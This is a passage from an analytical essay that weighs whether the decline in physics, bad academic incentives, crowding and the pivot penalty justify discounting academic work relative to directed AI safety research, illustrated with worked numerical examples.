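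He linked those words to a source he didn't name. It may have been the *Atlantic* essay by Collison and Nielsen, which claims that "science has slowed enormously per dollar or hour spent," but this is a guess. The essay says the evidence "demands a large-scale institutional response," though it also calls for a better understanding of the cause. Better institutions might help even if bad ones didn't cause the slowdown.

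Leech doesn't explain how physics bears on AI safety. A sceptical reader could argue as follows:

1. Physics gets much less from each unit of research input than it used to.
2. This fall reflects how academia works.
3. Academic work near AI safety suffers from the same fault.
4. We should therefore discount that work by more than we otherwise would.

The argument also assumes that the fault hurts academics more than directed researchers, and that the discount doesn't already account for it. The first assumption is needed because the discount compares the two groups.

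### Is academia to blame for the decline in physics?

Physicists probably make fewer great discoveries per person now than they did between the wars. But most of the physicists who worked out quantum mechanics in the 1920s also held university posts, so a critic of academia has to argue that academia has changed since then, for example through the growing use of citations to judge scientists.

Chemists and medical researchers went through the same changes, often at the same universities. Yet only physics declined in the survey of Nobel-winning discoveries that Clancy describes. A fault that all three sciences share can't by itself explain why physics did worse.

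The record of research on chips and crops suggests that productivity falls in both universities and companies. If so, falling returns are no reason to rate universities lower relative to companies, where many directed safety researchers work.

*The Growing Allocative Inefficiency of the U.S. Higher Education Sector* reports rising productivity at American universities. Output per researcher grew by 1.4% to 6.7% a year between 1981 and 1999, reaching 1.3 to 3.2 times its 1981 level. Such studies usually count papers and citations, so this is weak evidence that academics were doing better. The study also found diminishing returns to research, and that research had shifted towards universities where productivity was growing more slowly. That shift is an institutional fault, but it has little to do with how hard physics has become.

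Poor organisation may have made the decline in physics worse, but the decline is weak evidence of how badly universities work, because so much else could have caused it.

### Which faults would follow academics into AI safety?

If the easy discoveries in physics have run out, the cause is the subject itself. A physicist who moves to AI safety works on different problems, some of them only a few years old, and working at a university doesn't make those problems harder.

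Adjacent academics, though, have stayed in subjects such as robustness, game theory and formal verification, some of which are decades old. If researchers in one of these subjects now find half as many results per year of work as they once did, and the same share of results helps with safety, each researcher helps safety half as much. That would be a fair reason to raise the discount, but it would require evidence about game theory or machine learning, not physics. In machine learning, it isn't clear that the absolute gain per researcher is falling.

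Academics who moved into a new subject would still face bad incentives, because they would still need papers, grants and promotion. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports that a study of 41 million papers linked AI use to a narrower range of topics and also found that scientists who used AI advanced faster in their careers. A young academic in AI safety has the same career incentive to use AI.

Directed researchers have bad incentives too. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for discussion of its downsides. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

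The discount should therefore cover only the difference between academics and directed researchers. If bad incentives reduce academics' useful output by 50% and directed researchers' by 30%, an academic produces 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, as much useful output as a directed researcher. That justifies a discount of about 29%, not 50%.

Pressure to publish may even help in a young field. *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that writing papers forces people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems and brings the feedback AI safety needs. The argument seems more plausible for a field that develops many of its ideas in forum posts than for physics, where people already write more papers than anyone can read.

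Crowding depends on how many people work on the same questions, regardless of who employs them. Academics who moved into AI safety would face it only if the area they joined was also crowded.

### How much difference could crowding make?

Leech's model assumes that twice as many researchers achieve twice as much, though he admits that "intellectual impact is not linear in people." Crowding is a plausible problem in physics, and Physics Today's *It's all too much* accepts Chu and Evans's conclusions about large fields. The crowding exponent, λ, can show how much crowding might change Leech's result.

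Take the earlier illustration, with 585 relevant academics and 100 directed researchers. If each group's output is proportional to its size raised to the power λ, then before any discount:

academic output / directed output = (585 / 100)^λ

The ratio is 5.85 if λ is 1, about 3.8 if λ is 0.75 and about 2.4 if λ is 0.5. An 80% discount divides each ratio by five. The table also shows the ratios for the later figures of 675 relevant academics and 600 directed researchers. The figure for directed researchers comes from a 2025 headcount, while the one for academics is based on mostly invented values.

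| λ | 585 academics and 100 directed, before discount | After 80% discount | 675 academics and 600 directed, before discount | After 80% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.85 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 3.76 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 2.42 | 0.48 | 1.06 | 0.21 |

With the older figures, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the academic contribution relative to the directed one by 59%. Combined with Leech's 80%, this gives a total discount of about 92%, close to the 93% that Shlegeris's view implied. But the 59% cut is a penalty for the size of the group, and directed researchers would lose just as much per person if there were 585 of them. With the later figures, the groups are nearly the same size, and crowding lowers the relative academic contribution by only about 6%.

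The calculation assumes that researchers duplicate work only within their own group, so an academic never repeats what a directed researcher has done. That is unlikely in a subject such as interpretability, which both groups study. If all 685 people belonged to a single community, crowding would reduce everyone's output by the same proportion, and the ratio would stay at 5.85 for any value of λ.

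The calculation also treats the academics as a single community, although they work on many subjects. Suppose they were divided evenly among ten non-overlapping topics, while all the directed researchers worked on one. With λ at 0.5, the academics would produce 10 × √58.5, or about 76 units, and the directed researchers √100, or 10. The ratio would be 7.6, which is higher than it would be without crowding. If the directed researchers were also spread over ten topics, it would fall back to 2.4. We would need to count people by the questions they work on to know whether crowding justifies a discount, and Leech's headcount isn't broken down that way.

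The ratio also depends on what the 80% discount means. The table assumes that all 585 people crowd one another and that their results are worth a fifth as much, which gives 0.48 with λ at 0.5. If instead only a fifth of their work bears on the relevant questions, the equivalent of 117 people crowd one another, and the ratio rises to the square root of 1.17, or 1.08.

### Does the discount already include the fault?

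Leech's reasons for a high discount already included academics' bad incentives. Someone who blames the same incentives for falling returns in physics, and raises the discount further for that reason, is counting the incentives twice.

Suppose academics lose 60% of their usefulness because they aren't aiming at AI safety, then half of what remains because of bad incentives. They keep 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the discount is 80%. Halving the 0.2 because returns in physics have fallen would raise the discount to 90%, even though nobody has found a new fault in academia.

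Evidence from physics could still justify a larger discount if it showed that incentives did more damage than the reader had assumed. If she concluded that incentives remove 70% of what remains instead of 50%, academics would keep 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12, and the discount would rise to 88%.

Leech didn't build his 80% discount from separate parts, so nobody can tell how much of it allows for incentives. A reader who wants to use the evidence from physics should first estimate separately how much each cause, including crowding, adds to the discount.

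The loss from not aiming at the problem could be far larger than the loss from bad incentives. Leech wondered whether average academia is to research "as the average charity is to impact," in which case aiming directly at the problem might matter enormously. Falling returns in physics provide no evidence on this, because physicists are already aiming at discoveries in physics.

### The total contribution and the next researcher

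Leech estimated the total academic contribution, which can be very different from what one more academic would add.

With 585 relevant academics, 100 directed researchers, an 80% discount and a λ of 0.5, the academics together contribute 48% as much as the directed researchers, so Leech's claim that the two contributions are of the same order of magnitude would be correct. But one more relevant academic adds only about 8% as much as one more directed researcher, so a funder who could hire either at the same price should still choose the directed researcher.

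However, five PhD students cost about as much as one technical employee at OpenAI, based on Transformer's pay figures and ignoring tuition, supervision and computing. This difference in cost would cancel an 80% discount if λ were 1. With λ at 0.5, the students would still add only about 41% as much per dollar as the employee.

General funding for universities would do much worse. In the illustration, only 0.65% of academic AI research is relevant to safety, so a funder would have to create about 154 ordinary posts to get the equivalent of one relevant academic. A grant for a specific safety project avoids most of this waste. If the academic who receives it also adopts its aim, the part of the discount for not aiming at the problem no longer applies.

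The total contribution also depends on how much time is left before AGI. Leech points out that someone who expects AGI to take a century could have "pretty strong views on academic inadequacy" and still expect academics to have a substantial impact. Someone who expects AGI within two years would care much more about what researchers can do immediately.

### When a growing field helps less

One commenter on Leech's post offered a better reason than physics for the discount to rise over time. General research in a field produces fundamental models, tools and good practices, which help with any nearby problem. But as the field grows and branches, researchers who aren't aiming at a particular problem spread out in more directions. Enough general research would eventually solve any problem, but it becomes a less efficient way to do so.

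Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers spread evenly over ten branches, one of which matters for alignment. That branch has 100 researchers. If the field grows to 4,000 researchers spread evenly over 80 branches, that branch will have only 50.

Every researcher in this example could be as productive as before. The loss comes from the topics they work on, so a field could help less and less with alignment even without falling returns. A growing field may relieve crowding only by branching into topics that are less useful for alignment.

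The commenter expected past AI research to have contributed significantly to alignment, but expected general academic work to lose value much faster than directed work unless alignment became one of the field's main interests. The commenter was unsure how close alignment would come to that. Safety papers have since become far more common at leading machine learning conferences. If many of them help with alignment, the model implies that the discount should have fallen since 2020, but alignment may still be on a neglected branch if most of them only stop current chatbots from giving dangerous answers.

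Another commenter replying to Leech thought formal methods would become useful for AI safety only after more safety research had produced formal specifications. Formal methods let researchers prove that a program meets a precise specification, but nobody has one for recognising kittens, let alone for a system that doesn't manipulate people. The field could therefore grow for years with each new academic adding almost nothing to safety, though its methods could become valuable later. Others were more hopeful, and one mentioned that Stanford and Carnegie Mellon were trying to combine formal methods with AI safety.

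How much academics can help may also depend on the kind of question. A commenter suggested that answers to fundamental mathematical or philosophical questions often come by chance, from people who are free to pursue them and happen to know something relevant. If making AGI safe is mainly an engineering project, perhaps only the engineers building it will know what to do, just as the Wright brothers could have offered little help in making a modern jet safe. An 80% discount could then be much too high for a mathematician and much too low for someone studying systems unlike those the companies build.

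### Should researchers leave mature fields?

Low returns in physics can also be a reason to bring academics into AI safety. If one more year of work adds little to physics, the field loses little when a physicist leaves. Suppose we could measure both subjects in the same units, and another year of a physicist's work was worth 1 while another year of an experienced safety researcher's work was worth 5. A physicist who could match that researcher would do five times as much good by moving.

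The case for moving from physics to another field is strongest if physics has run out of easy discoveries. If physics is crowded, moving helps as long as the new field is less crowded. If bad incentives explain the falling returns, moving to another university department may achieve little.

The physicist wouldn't start as an experienced safety researcher, though. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in *Nature*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. This pivot penalty appeared across fields, career stages and funding conditions, and also during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many scientists had good reason to change topic. They also found that adapting to new topics had become harder over time.

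A 60% penalty would reduce the value of the physicist's year in AI safety from 5 to 2, still twice its value in physics. With a penalty above 80%, her year would be worth more in physics. The decision therefore depends on the size of the penalty and on how much more valuable safety research is, and nobody has measured the second.

Citations may also understate how well scientists do when they change topic. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the study had neglected the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer could explain some of the result. For example, if work on a new topic takes longer to gain recognition, an early count of citations will make the pivot penalty look too large. Researchers who change topic may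 also have been doing badly in their old one, in which case the move didn't cause all of the difference.

The penalty would matter less if it faded as people learned the new subject. A researcher who loses 60% of her output for three years and nothing afterwards loses only 9% of her output over a 20-year career. But if AGI arrives after three years, she will have lost 60% of the safety work she could have done before then.

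The penalty for changing fields grows with the distance between them, so academics in fields close to AI safety should lose less by moving than physicists would. Someone who already studies robustness or interpretability can still use much of what she knows. Suppose the whole 80% discount arises because she isn't aiming at AI safety, and that changing her aim reduces her output by 30%. Her work would then rise from 20% to 70% of a directed researcher's, or three and a half times as much as before.
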